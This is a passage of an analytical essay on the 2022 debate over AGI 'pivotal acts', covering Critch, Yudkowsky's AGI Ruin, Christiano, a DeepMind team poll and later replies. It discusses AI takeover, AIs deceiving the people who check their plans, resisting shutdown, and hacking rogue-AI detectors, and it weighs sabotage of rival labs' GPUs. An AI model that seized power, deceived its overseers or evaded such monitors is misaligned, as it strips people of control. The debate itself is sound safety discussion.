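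Giving the job to a government has its own dangers. One commenter imagined a company handing its AGI to a government so that the government could stop other projects. Whoever had manoeuvred into the right positions would then keep giving the AGI orders, and sooner or later somebody would give a catastrophic one. The commenter expected no better from a coalition of AI companies. This objection is stronger against handing over an AGI, which can do many things for its owner, than against handing over a device that can only destroy electronics, so it favours the specialised tools in Idea A.

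### Could anyone carry it out?

Critch and most of his critics argued as if a lab with a safe AGI could carry out the sabotage if it chose to. One commenter with engineering experience called much of this "wizardry" and thought the limits were time and materials, which intelligence does not quickly overcome. The commenter cited Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers, probably two states, knew exactly which machines they were attacking but destroyed only about 10% of them. A pivotal act would have to reach every rival project, including those on isolated networks, and many projects would have backups elsewhere and spare chips in storage. GPUs also have no obvious weakness like that of centrifuges, which spin so fast that bad instructions can make them tear themselves apart.

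Tiny robots would face different obstacles. The commenter estimated that finding the solution had taken less than 1% of the effort in past engineering projects. The rest had gone into building it, finding out why it didn't work and trying again. Even standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage, and some took a year or more by 2022. A secret robot factory would also need custom machines and many contractors, one of whom would eventually talk about it.

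Another participant said the right comparison was with living things, which copy and assemble themselves from simple, abundant ingredients. The engineer answered that somebody still has to make the first one. Pfizer already had a complete production line for its COVID-19 vaccine when it was trying to cut the time for a batch from 15 weeks to 8.

An AGI might still design a faster method, and a delay of several months need not ruin a project with a two-year lead. But the delay makes the project hard to hide, and governments that notice would have time to seize it. A reader observed that this problem would not arise if a state were carrying out the plan. The engineer also thought that a hostile AI would have to spend the same amount of time building before it could take over. If that is right, people would have more time to notice an unsafe AGI and respond, which makes a pre-emptive attack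 on every other project less urgent.

### Technical and political ability

The engineer's objection illustrates the trade-off between technical and political ability that a commenter proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum. A lab acting alone has to hide its factories and then defend itself against every government, so its AI must be extremely capable. A lab backed by a powerful government can succeed with a weaker AI, which should be easier to align and test. The commenter compared this to giving phone apps only the permissions they need.

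The commenter also suggested doing political groundwork before a crisis. A shock such as COVID-19 can change officials' priorities, though it does not make them any smarter. Someone who had already met everyone at the US Food and Drug Administration, built vaccine factories and designed emergency trials before the pandemic could have got a vaccine approved much faster. The suggestion partly answers the complaint that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, because it gives particular people work to do before anyone in power is interested. That work could still be wasted if AI gives no warning shock, or if the first shock kills everyone.

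Critch welcomed the idea and said that people had been treating a trade-off as an either-or choice. He had considered writing about the boundary between doing as much good as possible alone and preserving norms of consent. He thought technical ability helped more with acting alone, and political ability more with keeping others' consent. When a reader objected that calling regulation "legitimate" conflated whether a thing works, whether the authorities have approved it and whether one's boss allows it, Critch replaced the word with a phrase about "a broader base of consensual actors". Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed a way for many such actors to produce the change together.

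## AGI Ruin and the claim that no weak pivotal act exists, June 2022

Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on 5 June 2022, about seven weeks after Critch's post. After several failed attempts to write a well-organised account of why AGI would kill everyone, he released 43 numbered points instead. Most of them concern the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals. The first nine and a few later ones concern what a safe AI would have to accomplish. In these, Yudkowsky argues that somebody must use AGI to perform a pivotal act, and that no AI weak enough to be harmless could perform one.

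Yudkowsky had little hope left for the task AGI of MIRI's 2017 plan. He wrote that trying to build a sovereign that wants exactly what humanity would want would fail, because nobody could teach an AI anything so complicated on the first attempt. He thought building a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off, was less hopeless but still unworkable, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. He compared it to training a system on arithmetic until it understands the subject and then expecting it to hold, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. "AGI Ruin" turned the pivotal act from one step in the 2017 plan into a test that he expected every existing alignment proposal to fail.

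### Why somebody would need a large act

Yudkowsky started from his two-year time limit, after which he expected ever weaker actors, with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power, to become able to destroy the world. He saw no sign that the strongest actors would hold back, and he thought their restraint would only postpone the danger. The leaders of Facebook AI Research, one of the largest laboratories, openly scorned talk of AGI safety. He also argued that people would have to succeed on their first attempt with an AI able to kill them. He thought either the deadline or the single attempt would be enough to make alignment a terrifying problem by historical standards.

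If a group builds a safe AI and does nothing more, another group can still build a dangerous one just as soon. Yudkowsky applied this to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. If researchers found that a medium-strength AI was planning to kill them, DeepMind could refuse to run it, but nobody would have learned how to build a strong AI without such plans, and Facebook AI Research could still destroy the world two years later.

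He therefore wanted a very large act, and he again used burning all GPUs as his measure of the power required, though he called it a mild overestimate. He tested alignment proposals by asking how each would help to align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. Many clever-sounding ideas failed this test, he wrote, because the systems they applied to either couldn't do this or would be hard to align if they could.

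### Why a weak system could not do it

A weak pivotal act, in Yudkowsky's sense, has to meet three conditions. The AI must be so limited that it would be harmless even if its goals were bad. The act must stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. And it must be something people cannot already do without the AI.

Yudkowsky argued that no AI could be both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to stop others from building dangerous AGI. People cannot stop AGI development by themselves because the other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are. An AI that stopped it would therefore have to find a method that people were not close to finding, and he thought any system able to do that would be dangerous. He compared such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the design features that prevent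 a meltdown. As an example of a safe but inadequate act, he described setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything. This might improve public debate, but it would not stop Facebook AI Research or an open-source group from developing AGI.

Two later points in the list argue against possible ways around this problem. One way is to train the AI on millions of safe, cheap exercises and then use it once on the real task. Yudkowsky knew of no exercise that was both safe and close enough to a pivotal task. A project can't practise burning GPUs a thousand times, because people would notice. The AI's skill and good behaviour would both have to hold up in a situation very unlike its training.

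The other proposal is to have the AI write a plan that people check before anyone carries it out. Yudkowsky argued that people cannot work out what a plan beyond human ability will do, because it has to use facts about the world that they do not know. If people can foresee all of a plan's effects, he wrote, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field. He gave the example that people in the thirteenth century could see the correct design of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design uses laws of physics they hadn't discovered.

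Stopping everyone else from building a deadly AGI must take more ability than people have unaided, or somebody could do it today. A weak pivotal act would use an AI strong enough to do this but too weak to kill everyone if its goals were bad. Yudkowsky claims that no such AI is possible, because any AI able to stop everyone else could also kill everyone if its makers got its goals wrong. He discusses training and checking because either method, if it worked, might make an AI that powerful safe to use.

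However, an AI's abilities can be uneven. It might be superhuman at chemistry and poor at deceiving people, in which case it could be strong enough for the task without being able to take over. Yudkowsky answered, as he had answered Ngo, that whatever learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. A LessWrong user who reviewed the list in April 2026 thought this had turned out wrong in the way that mattered, because companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular skills and their models improved much faster at those skills than at others. A critic replied that software engineering, the skill companies had trained hardest, was one of the most dangerous because it helps people build stronger AI. The critic also argued that training on a narrow set of problems soon stops helping, so companies end up improving a model at everything. Others in the thread thought that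 training had carried over to other skills less than this implied. The evidence counts against the strict version of the car comparison, but it is not very reassuring if the skills companies most want to sell also speed up AI research.

### Forecasts and failed searches

Some steps in the argument are forecasts that events can confirm or refute, such as how fast other developers catch up with the leader, how far skills spread from the tasks an AI trains on, and whether governments could hold back the hardware. The 2026 reviewer thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about the hardware. The reviewer argued that training the best models required exponentially more resources than in 2022, and that producing and running them took the close cooperation of many hundreds of thousands of people, so serious governments could stop the work for more than two years. A commenter answered that Yudkowsky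 had denied only that restraint could last, because somebody in a small country would eventually have enough GPUs. The two claims are compatible. Growing resource requirements limit who can reach the frontier first, while better algorithms reduce the resources needed to match what the leaders did some years ago, and the deadline depends on both.

Yudkowsky gave one positive reason for the claim that no weak pivotal act exists, which is that preventing AGI everywhere takes a great deal of power. He also argued that nobody in the community had named such an act because "nothing like that exists", and that there was no clever reason for one to exist that people had overlooked. He argued similarly about training exercises, saying that people had looked for a suitable one and not found it.

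The alignment community's failure to name a weak pivotal act is fairly poor evidence that none exists if few people looked for one. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one of Yudkowsky's defenders complained that effective altruists and rationalists had mostly avoided thinking about pivotal acts for years. Some had treated AGI as an enjoyable puzzle, and others had avoided a frightening-sounding idea because they wanted to look respectable. A reader admitted keeping quiet for fear of giving bad people ideas, and because they believed smarter people were considering the matter in private. People also kept objections to themselves. Yudkowsky asked "Why privately?!" when a researcher mentioned having privately listed disagreements with *AGI Ruin*.

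In 2024 a LessWrong user proposed a counterexample in which engineered bacteria that decompose metal would be spread around the world to destroy every GPU. The user accused Yudkowsky of confusing burning only the GPUs, which requires great precision, with burning at least the GPUs, which does not. The user also objected that Yudkowsky took it for granted that an AI would have to carry out the act. The user defined an act as weak if it posed no significant risk of human extinction. It could be illegal and immoral, and it only had to be possible within the coming decades.

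Commenters rejected the biology first. The microbes the proposer cited feed on other things and corrode iron through their waste. Bacteria that do get energy from metals need the metals dissolved in water. Known bacteria wear away exposed steel by a small fraction of a millimetre a year. It would be far harder to engineer bacteria that could attack any metal anywhere, even under paint, and keep that ability as they evolved. Such bacteria might also kill everyone, since some metals are essential to life. Bacteria that ate only iron or steel would leave people other materials for building computers.

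Others objected that the plan worked only by bringing down industrial society. One remarked that an asteroid of the right size would do the same, and another thought that Yudkowsky's definition did not cover the collapse of civilisation, since there are many obvious ways to cause one without killing everybody. The proposer accepted the criticisms and admitted to having felt uneasy about condemning 99.9% of humanity, roughly eight billion people, to death. The proposer's milder idea was to buy up most of the world's GPUs, but a commenter predicted that manufacturers would expand production within about five years and that prices would end up lower than before.

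The bacteria proposal barely weakens Yudkowsky's claim, because it involves no weak AI. It relies on people working by themselves, over decades, to do something they cannot yet do, so it misses the deadline and does not use a harmless system to supply the missing ability.

### Christiano's reply

Later in June 2022 Christiano answered the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which gave 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, most of them without argument. He agreed that powerful AI might well take control from humanity deliberately and permanently, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that the world might respond uselessly even if everyone recognised the danger. He also agreed that getting every country to refrain from building powerful AI would take a kind of coordination that had often failed when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. Christiano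 called the notion of a pivotal act misguided even though his view of the danger and the politics was nearly the same as Yudkowsky's.

Christiano thought that aligned AIs could shorten the dangerous period in several ways, none of them decisive. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy", the untaken opportunities that an unaligned AI might exploit to grow explosively. For example, if other AIs had already found the profitable investments and repaired the insecure computers, a hostile new AI would have less to exploit. He thought the search for one decisive act led to unrealistic stories about the future and bad ideas about what AI companies should do.

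Of these three methods, better alignment research helps only if careless developers adopt it, and demonstrations help only if somebody in power acts on them. Only the third needs no cooperation from careless developers, and it works only while well-behaved AIs stay ahead. Christiano could accept these limits because he expected progress to be gradual. He argued that by the time an AI could design nanotechnology, other AIs would already have killed everyone by more ordinary means or transformed research. He did not think a dangerous AI could hide its abilities for long, because training favours systems that do impressive things. He also expected that AIs would be able to speed up alignment research greatly before they could double the pace of AI research. He granted that this would not make the problem go away, since AIs might fail at alignment just as people had.

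Christiano also disputed Yudkowsky's points about training and checking. He expected early powerful systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and to combine them in large projects alongside many people, so no AI would have to go straight from harmless exercises to nanotechnology. To the objection that people could not check an AI's plans, he replied that in almost every field it is much easier to verify a solution than to produce one. This is good evidence that people can check the work of honest colleagues, but Yudkowsky was concerned with an author who is at least as clever as the checker and wants to deceive him, and ordinary research offers fewer examples of that. Christiano answered that an AI trained mainly for research and given research tools would probably become superhuman at research before it became superhuman at manipulation. If he is right, there may be a period when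 people can still check the work of an AI that is better at science than they are.

Christiano's main political objection was to Yudkowsky's examples, many of which involve a laboratory that gains overwhelming power and uses it only for a limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano pointed out that the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, so governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard a covert takeover would be and how strongly states would react. He admitted that a political restriction on AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave it a much better chance than Yudkowsky gave to human survival. Christiano argued that anyone who thinks attempting a pivotal act will almost certainly kill everybody needs to be extremely confident about politics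 before ruling out a political restriction, and he saw no sign that Yudkowsky knew enough about government to be that confident.

Much of this depends on how much time there is. In the comments, Christiano put the chance of a singularity, meaning explosive AI-driven change, at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Another participant thought that anyone who put it at 50% by 2030 should also expect faster AI progress, fewer useful warnings, less competent governments and less progress in alignment. All of these would hurt Christiano's gradual methods. A different commenter doubted that helpful AIs would arrive on the same technical path as dangerous ones. They expected language models to remain fairly safe and limited while other researchers developed AIs that learn and plan more like a brain. They thought the time between the first widely noticed success of that kind and an AI able to destroy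 the world might be a couple of years or even zero. Companies have since blurred this division by giving language models large amounts of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

The response to COVID-19 had lowered Christiano's confidence that humanity would rise to a new challenge. A commenter thought he was too pessimistic about governments, since early responses had ranged from very poor in the United States to quite competent in Taiwan, with sensible early measures in countries such as Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland. The commenter added that one well-informed adviser at the right moment could make a large difference. A sceptic answered that previous experience of SARS had helped, that masks and closed borders are small measures compared with anything that would stop AI, and that a virus does not fight back intelligently. The first commenter thought governments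 might respond better to AI because it might threaten both people and states, while COVID-19 had threatened people more than states.

### The DeepMind alignment team's poll

Yudkowsky expected DeepMind to be one of the companies near the front, so its safety researchers' views on his list mattered. Eight members of its alignment team rated the points and published the results in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, where they said they did not speak for the company. Vika (2022), in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, dates the poll to 12 August 2022.

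The claim that a pivotal act is necessary was among the four points that drew the most disagreement. The team thought that somebody must end the acute risk period, but did not accept that a few actors had to do it with one unilateral action. Members explained many of their ratings in comments. The table counts only the explained ratings on the points about pivotal acts, so each row covers between two and five of the eight people.

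| Yudkowsky's claim | Agree or mostly agree | Unclear | Disagree or mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world cannot just decide against AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| A weak or narrow system is not enough | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A pivotal act is necessary | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No weak pivotal act exists | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Performing one means running a dangerous AI | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Safe, cheap training cannot prepare an AI for one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
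| People cannot check a plan strong enough to save the world | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The three people who agreed that no weak pivotal act exists all attached conditions. One agreed if "pivotal act" meant a discrete, powerful action that changes the whole situation, another if the act had to prevent every other AGI from coming into existence, and the third with reservations about cooperation. One member accepted that a weak system is not enough only on the assumption that the world can't cooperate to avoid AGI, and another accepted the danger of performing a pivotal act only if narrow systems are insufficient. For these members, most of the argument depended on Yudkowsky's claim about cooperation, and none of the four who commented on that claim endorsed it. One thought an agreement among Western AI companies was feasible and might be enough to end the acute risk period, or at least to buy time.

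The strongest critic on the team preferred to use an AGI to explain the risks, improve regulation, persuade people to adopt stricter limits and speed up alignment work. This member rejected the idea that a tiny group is responsible for saving the world, and expected instead that a tiny group would want to build a dangerously ambitious AGI and most of humanity would support stopping it. The member who mostly agreed with Yudkowsky disliked only the word "act", because it suggests one fast move, and thought a strategy that people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough.

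Eight people on one team are a small sample, and people convinced that alignment is hopeless are unlikely to take jobs at an AI company to work on it. The ratings also combined whether a statement was true with whether it made catastrophe much more likely. Members often accepted a statement but doubted that it raised the risk much, and the team later wished it had asked for separate scores. A reader asked whether they objected to pivotal acts because such acts were unnecessary or because planning them did harm. One member answered that the main reason was that they were unnecessary. This member thought most of the team would consider a pivotal act unlikely to be needed, though they also shared objections like Critch's.

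In a later review, the poll's organiser was somewhat more hopeful about global cooperation, after a year in which many more people had endorsed concern about the risks. The organiser also judged that AI was becoming useful for alignment slightly sooner than it was becoming good at deception, but warned that this could change. Readers had meanwhile asked whether the team could stop a dangerous project at DeepMind. A member replied that the team could only make recommendations, and doubted that anybody could hold a complete veto, because the people who wanted to run the project could leave and start their own company.

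## Pivotal processes and the replies to them, June 2022

In April Critch had argued that AI companies should not plan to shut down their rivals by force, and some readers had asked what to do instead. He gave part of an answer on 17 June 2022, twelve days after *AGI Ruin*, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He still thought humanity needed a pivotal change of course, but he distinguished the pivotal outcome, a safer state of the world, from the means of reaching it. The means could be a pivotal act by one institution or a pivotal process spread over many.

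Critch quoted Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists and agreed with it. Yudkowsky had concluded from this that somebody would need a powerful AI to carry out a pivotal act. Critch concluded that no single actor should try, because anyone able to change the whole world alone is dangerous. Dividing the work among many institutions does not reduce the total power needed, but it can keep any of them from having enough to dominate the others. It also lets people start before anyone has AGI.

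Critch claimed that a process would be safer because it can change the world piecemeal. He admitted that getting a result through many actors is usually harder than through one, but thought this case was an exception. He argued that a group preparing to change the world by itself keeps alarming everyone else and has to recruit people who think like "villains", a word he took from Wentworth. The chief executive of such a company would have to wonder whether employees willing to break into other firms might slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company. He was thankful that no successful AGI lab was aiming at a pivotal act, at least not on its own.

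He argued that this was the safer and more practical thing to attempt, but he did not predict that humanity would succeed this way. Working piecemeal lets people notice and correct mistakes between steps, but it leaves gaps in the protection until the last step is complete, a drawback he did not discuss. If a single uncontrolled AI is enough to kill everyone, a half-finished process may protect people very little.

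### The AI immune system

Critch gave only one example of a pivotal outcome, which he called the "AI immune system". In this outcome, the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. A worldwide network of emitters is also ready to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. The emitters would use non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, like the emergency devices he had proposed in April.

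Critch would call it a pivotal act if one institution built all this and imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in various jurisdictions. He admitted that the system needed far more detail to be adequate, but asked readers to assume it would make the world safe so that they could concentrate on how it came about.

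Yudkowsky would not make that assumption. He asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AGIs would have to rewrite the world's software so that nobody could break into it even through flaws in the chips. He then asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether it would send AI drones to kill the political leaders who opposed the plan, so as to spare civilians, and who would control the drones afterwards.

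Yudkowsky explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any sufficient act would be. He argued that vague details easily make a proposal sound less frightening, and he recommended George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language". He said nobody could tell whether Critch had a less frightening plan until Critch described it more specifically.

Another participant understood Critch to claim that some pivotal outcomes are reachable without doing anything outside the Overton window, and Yudkowsky to reply that the immune system is not one of them. The participant drew a weaker conclusion from the reply, that nobody could yet name such an outcome, and a stronger one, that none exists. Yudkowsky's questions support only the weaker conclusion, since they concern a single sketch that Critch called incomplete.

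### Could anyone build it?

An engineer who had spent a career on hardware and software systems commented that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about security. Yudkowsky had mentioned Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly accesses a computer's memory until nearby bits change. The engineer replied that the attacker has to know the exact hardware and software, get the target to run the attacker's code, and keep that code running without interruption for minutes or days. Dozens of researchers had reproduced the attack in the eight years since its discovery, but the engineer knew of no criminal or spy who had used it. Designers can protect a satellite, for example, by storing its program in memory that nobody can rewrite and having three computers vote on every result. These protections don't require superhuman AI, though they suit equipment with one narrow job much better than an ordinary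 laptop, which has to run other people's code.

The engineer was much less hopeful about the emitters. As far as the engineer knew, non-nuclear pulse weapons depend on a chemical explosive, so the network would consist of missiles fired at suspected computers, and a false alarm would launch one. If the network were in the United States and the suspected AI in China or Russia, firing would mean attacking another country, which might not have agreed to the plan.

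Somebody also has to detect the rogue AI. Another participant suspected that any system able to do this would be complex enough for the AI to hack. The engineer replied that many machines could inspect internet traffic, each able to send only short alerts in a fixed format to a central computer with no internet connection. Each machine would also send a signal about 100 times a second so the central computer could detect a crash. People would review every alert before anything fired. An attacker who controlled an inspecting machine could still send a false alert and perhaps direct the weapon at a target of their choice.

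The other participant replied that the detector would still have four ways to fail:

- If it is inaccurate and quick to fire, it shuts down ordinary computers.
- If it is inaccurate and slow to fire, it misses the AI.
- If it is accurate but its makers never update it, they must have solved a very hard problem once and for all, without testing it on newer AIs.
- If it is accurate because they keep updating it, an AI can attack the people and software that supply the updates.

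The engineer had already granted that the system could fail without being hacked if its method of recognising rogue AI was wrong. Both participants doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" had a definite meaning yet.

This exchange confirms part of Yudkowsky's complaint. Critch's phrase about equipment "appearing to be running rogue AI agents" hides a detection problem that nobody in the discussion knew how to solve, and his peaceful-sounding emitters may be weapons that fire across borders. The exchange also shows that some security improvements do not require superhuman programmers.

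Yudkowsky's word "dictatorship" is harder to defend. Critch described several states installing emitters in their own jurisdictions, where each could keep control of its equipment. They would need shared rules about when to fire, but they would not need a single ruler, and no member could easily turn the network against the rest. They would have a strong reason to coerce states that refused to join, because a rogue AI needs only one country without emitters. How much force that takes depends on how many refuse. A coalition of most great powers threatening a handful of small states is very different from one company threatening everybody, but it is still frightening for the small states, and Critch's label does not make it consensual.

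Yudkowsky's demand for detail also applies to his own side. He was frank about destroying GPUs but said much less about who would enforce the ban afterwards, and he had not named the act he preferred.

One commenter thought the argument should be about particular outcomes, because acts and processes probably cannot reach the same ones. The standard pivotal act leaves nobody else with the hardware to build an AGI. Readers can see why that world is safe and how an AGI might bring it about, but the commenter could not see a process that would. The commenter was not sure that one actor had to make the change by surprise, but knew of no equally concrete alternative. This objection weakens Critch's request to set the outcome aside, because a process can only reach outcomes that its participants will accept. Comparing the two routes requires at least one outcome that many governments might plausibly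 agree to build. An enforced agreement to limit AI hardware, which MIRI later favoured, is a better candidate than the immune system because inspectors would look for chips rather than rogue intentions.

Another commenter repeated the objection from April that the company would not really choose whether to act alone, because an aligned AGI would talk it into or out of doing so. Someone replied that a process might succeed before then by ensuring that nobody builds an autonomous AGI until alignment is solved. The commenter accepted that, but thought a Manhattan Project on alignment was much more likely to succeed than any such process. The argument assumes that people can tell an aligned AGI from one that only appears aligned. Rival companies cannot check this in advance, so they would still have to rely on what the company says it intends.

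### The worlds that need an act

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes and said that people should use one if it was the option most likely to succeed. But he wanted people to look for better options of every kind. He liked the idea of using AGI to make fast, accurate emulations of human brains and then running thousands of copies of the best thinkers. Besides solving alignment, as Yudkowsky's uploaded researchers on Arbital were supposed to do, these copies would monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without destroying property on a large scale. This would do less damage than melting GPUs, though one group would still have everyone else under surveillance.

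Bensinger thought that something fairly local and sudden would probably be necessary. He worried that people told to look only for processes would design plans like Rube Goldberg machines, which do a simple job through a long chain of steps. With so many actors and layers, it would be hard to see which part of a plan was supposed to save the world, and so hard to find its flaws. He also expected committees to slow down plans that might otherwise have worked.

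Bensinger also objected to Critch's word "safer". Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration banned some testing, which reduced the risk that a test would do harm but exposed people to far more harm from the virus. Similarly, a company that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may still happen. He supported sensible, non-adversarial ways of slowing the whole field. He did not want to slow a careful project that was already building and deploying its AGI, because he expected that careless projects would be faster and that an AGI would destroy the world within a few years if nobody prevented it. His argument is strongest against delays that do nothing for alignment. It does not cover outside checks that could catch the careful project's mistakes, which would be as deadly as anyone else's.

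His main complaint was that, as he understood it, Critch was asking people to shun the concept of a pivotal act and those who spoke well of it. He wrote that someone who thinks there is, for example, a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should promote pivotal processes but also try to reduce the stigma on pivotal acts, so that humanity can still survive if it does need one. He compared a pivotal act to the key for a specific lock, which people need whether or not they like the idea.

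A simple model, which does not come from Bensinger or anyone else in the debate, illustrates the trade-off in his argument. Of the worlds in which humanity has some chance of survival, let p be the share in which somebody has to perform a pivotal act. Suppose that stigma raises the chance of survival by g in the worlds that need no act and lowers it by c in the worlds that do. Stigma then helps overall if (1 − p)g > pc, or equivalently if g/c > p/(1 − p).

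| Share of survivable worlds that need an act (p) | Stigma pays if its gain elsewhere exceeds this multiple of its cost |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 95% | 19 |

If the chance that a pivotal act is needed is 10%, Bensinger's figure, then a stigma that lowers the chance of survival by nine percentage points in the worlds that need an act has to raise it by more than one point in the others to be worthwhile. Critch could reasonably believe that it does, because he thought that talk of pivotal acts frightens rival labs into racing, which would do harm in every world where the solution depends on their cooperation. Bensinger is right that even a small chance of needing an act counts against stigma, but someone who holds the beliefs he described can consistently favour it.

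Stigmatising discussion of pivotal acts may also be less harmful than Bensinger assumed. In a world that needs a pivotal act, public discussion helps people to plan, but it also warns the governments and companies that would try to prevent one. Bensinger thought the planning mattered more, since a team that has discussed such an act for decades is less likely to botch it than one that thinks of it at the last minute. The harm also depends on what people stigmatise. In June Critch wrote that nobody should advocate pivotal acts by single actors, which leaves researchers free to study them. Bensinger feared that a norm against advocacy would silence the researchers too. He guessed that most people who thought a pivotal act necessary were already unwilling to say so. He blamed much of humanity's danger on people who soften their views to stay inside the Overton window, always towards treating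 AGI as ordinary business.

A commenter who agreed with Critch described the harm of frankness differently, arguing that people worried about AGI safety have to influence those building AGI, who will not trust a community that is planning a pivotal act. The choice between Bensinger's candour and Critch's restraint depends on whether decision-makers respect candour or are easily frightened, and neither man offered evidence of how they react.

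### What the term should cover

Ten days before Critch's post, Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, had asked people there to use "pivotal act" only in its strict sense. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, he recalled that he had not heard people discuss the term until 2020 and that it caught on after the MIRI conversations appeared. When he told people who used it for a mere delay that they also needed a plan for using the delay, they tended to react as if they had not thought of this. He thought many plans sounded helpful but would not end the acute risk period, even if people carried out all of them. He was unsure whether the solution had to be a single act and allowed that several plans might work together. But he wanted people who rejected the idea to stop using the term rather than weaken its meaning.

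The plea annoyed at least one reader, who opened the Arbital entry as Arnold had urged and soon gave up. The entry describes stretching the term as discourteous and refers to what "AI alignment researchers" mean by it. The reader suspected that these researchers were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office, and objected that the entry gave the impression of a whole field with settled vocabulary. Arnold thought the reader was oversensitive. He explained that Arbital had never got beyond a test version and that Yudkowsky had more or less been drafting a textbook there for a community he hoped to build.

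More than a year after Arnold's post, Mayer (2023) wrote in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* that many people still understood "pivotal act" as a dystopian plan to use AGI to take over the world. He recommended the Arbital entry again and described a pivotal act that would need no "monolithic control structure".

Critch's choice of words probably added to the confusion. The Arbital entry defines a pivotal act by how much difference it makes, whereas Critch distinguishes an act from a process by how many actors are involved. A treaty that ended the danger would therefore be a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense and the result of a pivotal process in Critch's. When Critch attacked acts and Bensinger defended them, they were partly talking about different plans. One commenter on Critch's June post imagined a LessWrong comment that changes the discussion and, after many further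 steps, leads people to solve alignment. The commenter asked whether this would involve a pivotal outcome and, if so, which act was the pivotal one. In Critch's terms, this is clearly a process that includes everyone who carried the idea forward. Whether the comment is a pivotal act under the Arbital definition is less clear, because it would make an enormous difference but only through what many other people did with it.

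### Smooth turns and sudden ones

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, wanted people to stop using the term. Under Arnold's post he argued that it divides actions into pivotal and other ones, when they differ by degrees, and that it encourages people to invent heroic deeds. He thought it replaced a messy problem with one that looked tidier but was harder. Making up a story about nanobots that destroy GPUs is easier than thinking about the whole complicated situation, he argued, but making the story come true may be much harder. He challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

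He compared AI with a nuclear power plant, which owes most of its safety to many layers of ordinary precaution. He granted that an armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by landing in the control room, shooting everyone and stopping the reactor safely. But he thought that most of the safety of AI, too, would have to come from less dramatic measures.

Bensinger replied that the lack of past examples means little because AGI is new. Kulveit's reactor comparison fits the problem of making one AI company careful, but applying it to every company in the world takes more argument. The owners of a nuclear plant want it to be safe, and regulators can inspect it. Defenders of pivotal acts worry about projects that will not add the safety layers, and they believe that any one such project could kill everyone.

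Kulveit thought developers would come under growing pressure to align their systems, because aligned systems would perform better and alignment tools would help to build competitive products. He did not claim that this commercial pressure would be enough on its own. He suggested looking for other forces, such as market incentives, culture or useful theory, and asking who or what could exert them. He thought the world might then gradually move onto a safe path without any event that people would recognise as important at the time. Bensinger put little hope in any path without major events, and expected humanity to die unless somebody used new technology to stop AGI from spreading.

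In a comment on Critch's post, Kulveit gave an example of what he thought the strict definition rules out, an effort with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If it worked, and each year converted a fifth of the developers who were still careless, about 11% of developers would be careless after ten years. That would nearly solve the problem if the careful majority could regulate the rest, or if its AIs could protect people from theirs. But if any careless developer with enough chips could destroy the world, the effort would mostly have reduced the number of people who might. The value of Kulveit's gradual changes therefore depends on how much partial progress counts, the same question that divided Christiano and Yudkowsky.

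Kulveit also thought that people on the MIRI side were already inclined to expect a sudden change in how AI systems work, a sudden rise in what individual systems can do, and a sudden rescue. He found it suspicious that these views went together so often, and suggested that a shared intuition led people to favour arguments that supported it.

Bensinger denied having a general belief in jumps. He said that different things work differently, and that nobody expects a washing machine to be a slight improvement on a chariot. He expected skills to carry over widely because problems have so much in common. For example, a machine that can multiply two-digit and four-digit numbers can probably multiply three-digit ones, and it is easier to teach someone to find their way around in general than to find their way everywhere except parking garages. He added that AGI would be an invention, and an invention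 does not work until some moment and then does. He argued that if AGI is suddenly a huge danger, people will have to act fast, so no hidden intuition is needed to explain why his views agree.

This explains why the views go together, but it also means they all depend on the same claim about AGI, so the three agreeing forecasts are not three separate pieces of evidence. The last step is the weakest, because a sudden danger does not always need a sudden response. People can spend decades building dikes against a flood that arrives in an hour. Bensinger would have to add that nobody can prepare in time, which is a judgement about politics, not about how intelligence works.

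Kulveit gave a 2 to 5% chance that the solution would be planned pivotal acts as most people on LessWrong thought of them. He agreed that the wider world would view many such proposals with suspicion if it paid attention. On LessWrong, he said, the stigma instead fell on gentler proposals, which people dismissed as unworkable or too optimistic. He wanted readers there to discuss more "boring" solutions that the world could roughly agree on, and the general public to hear about stranger possibilities.

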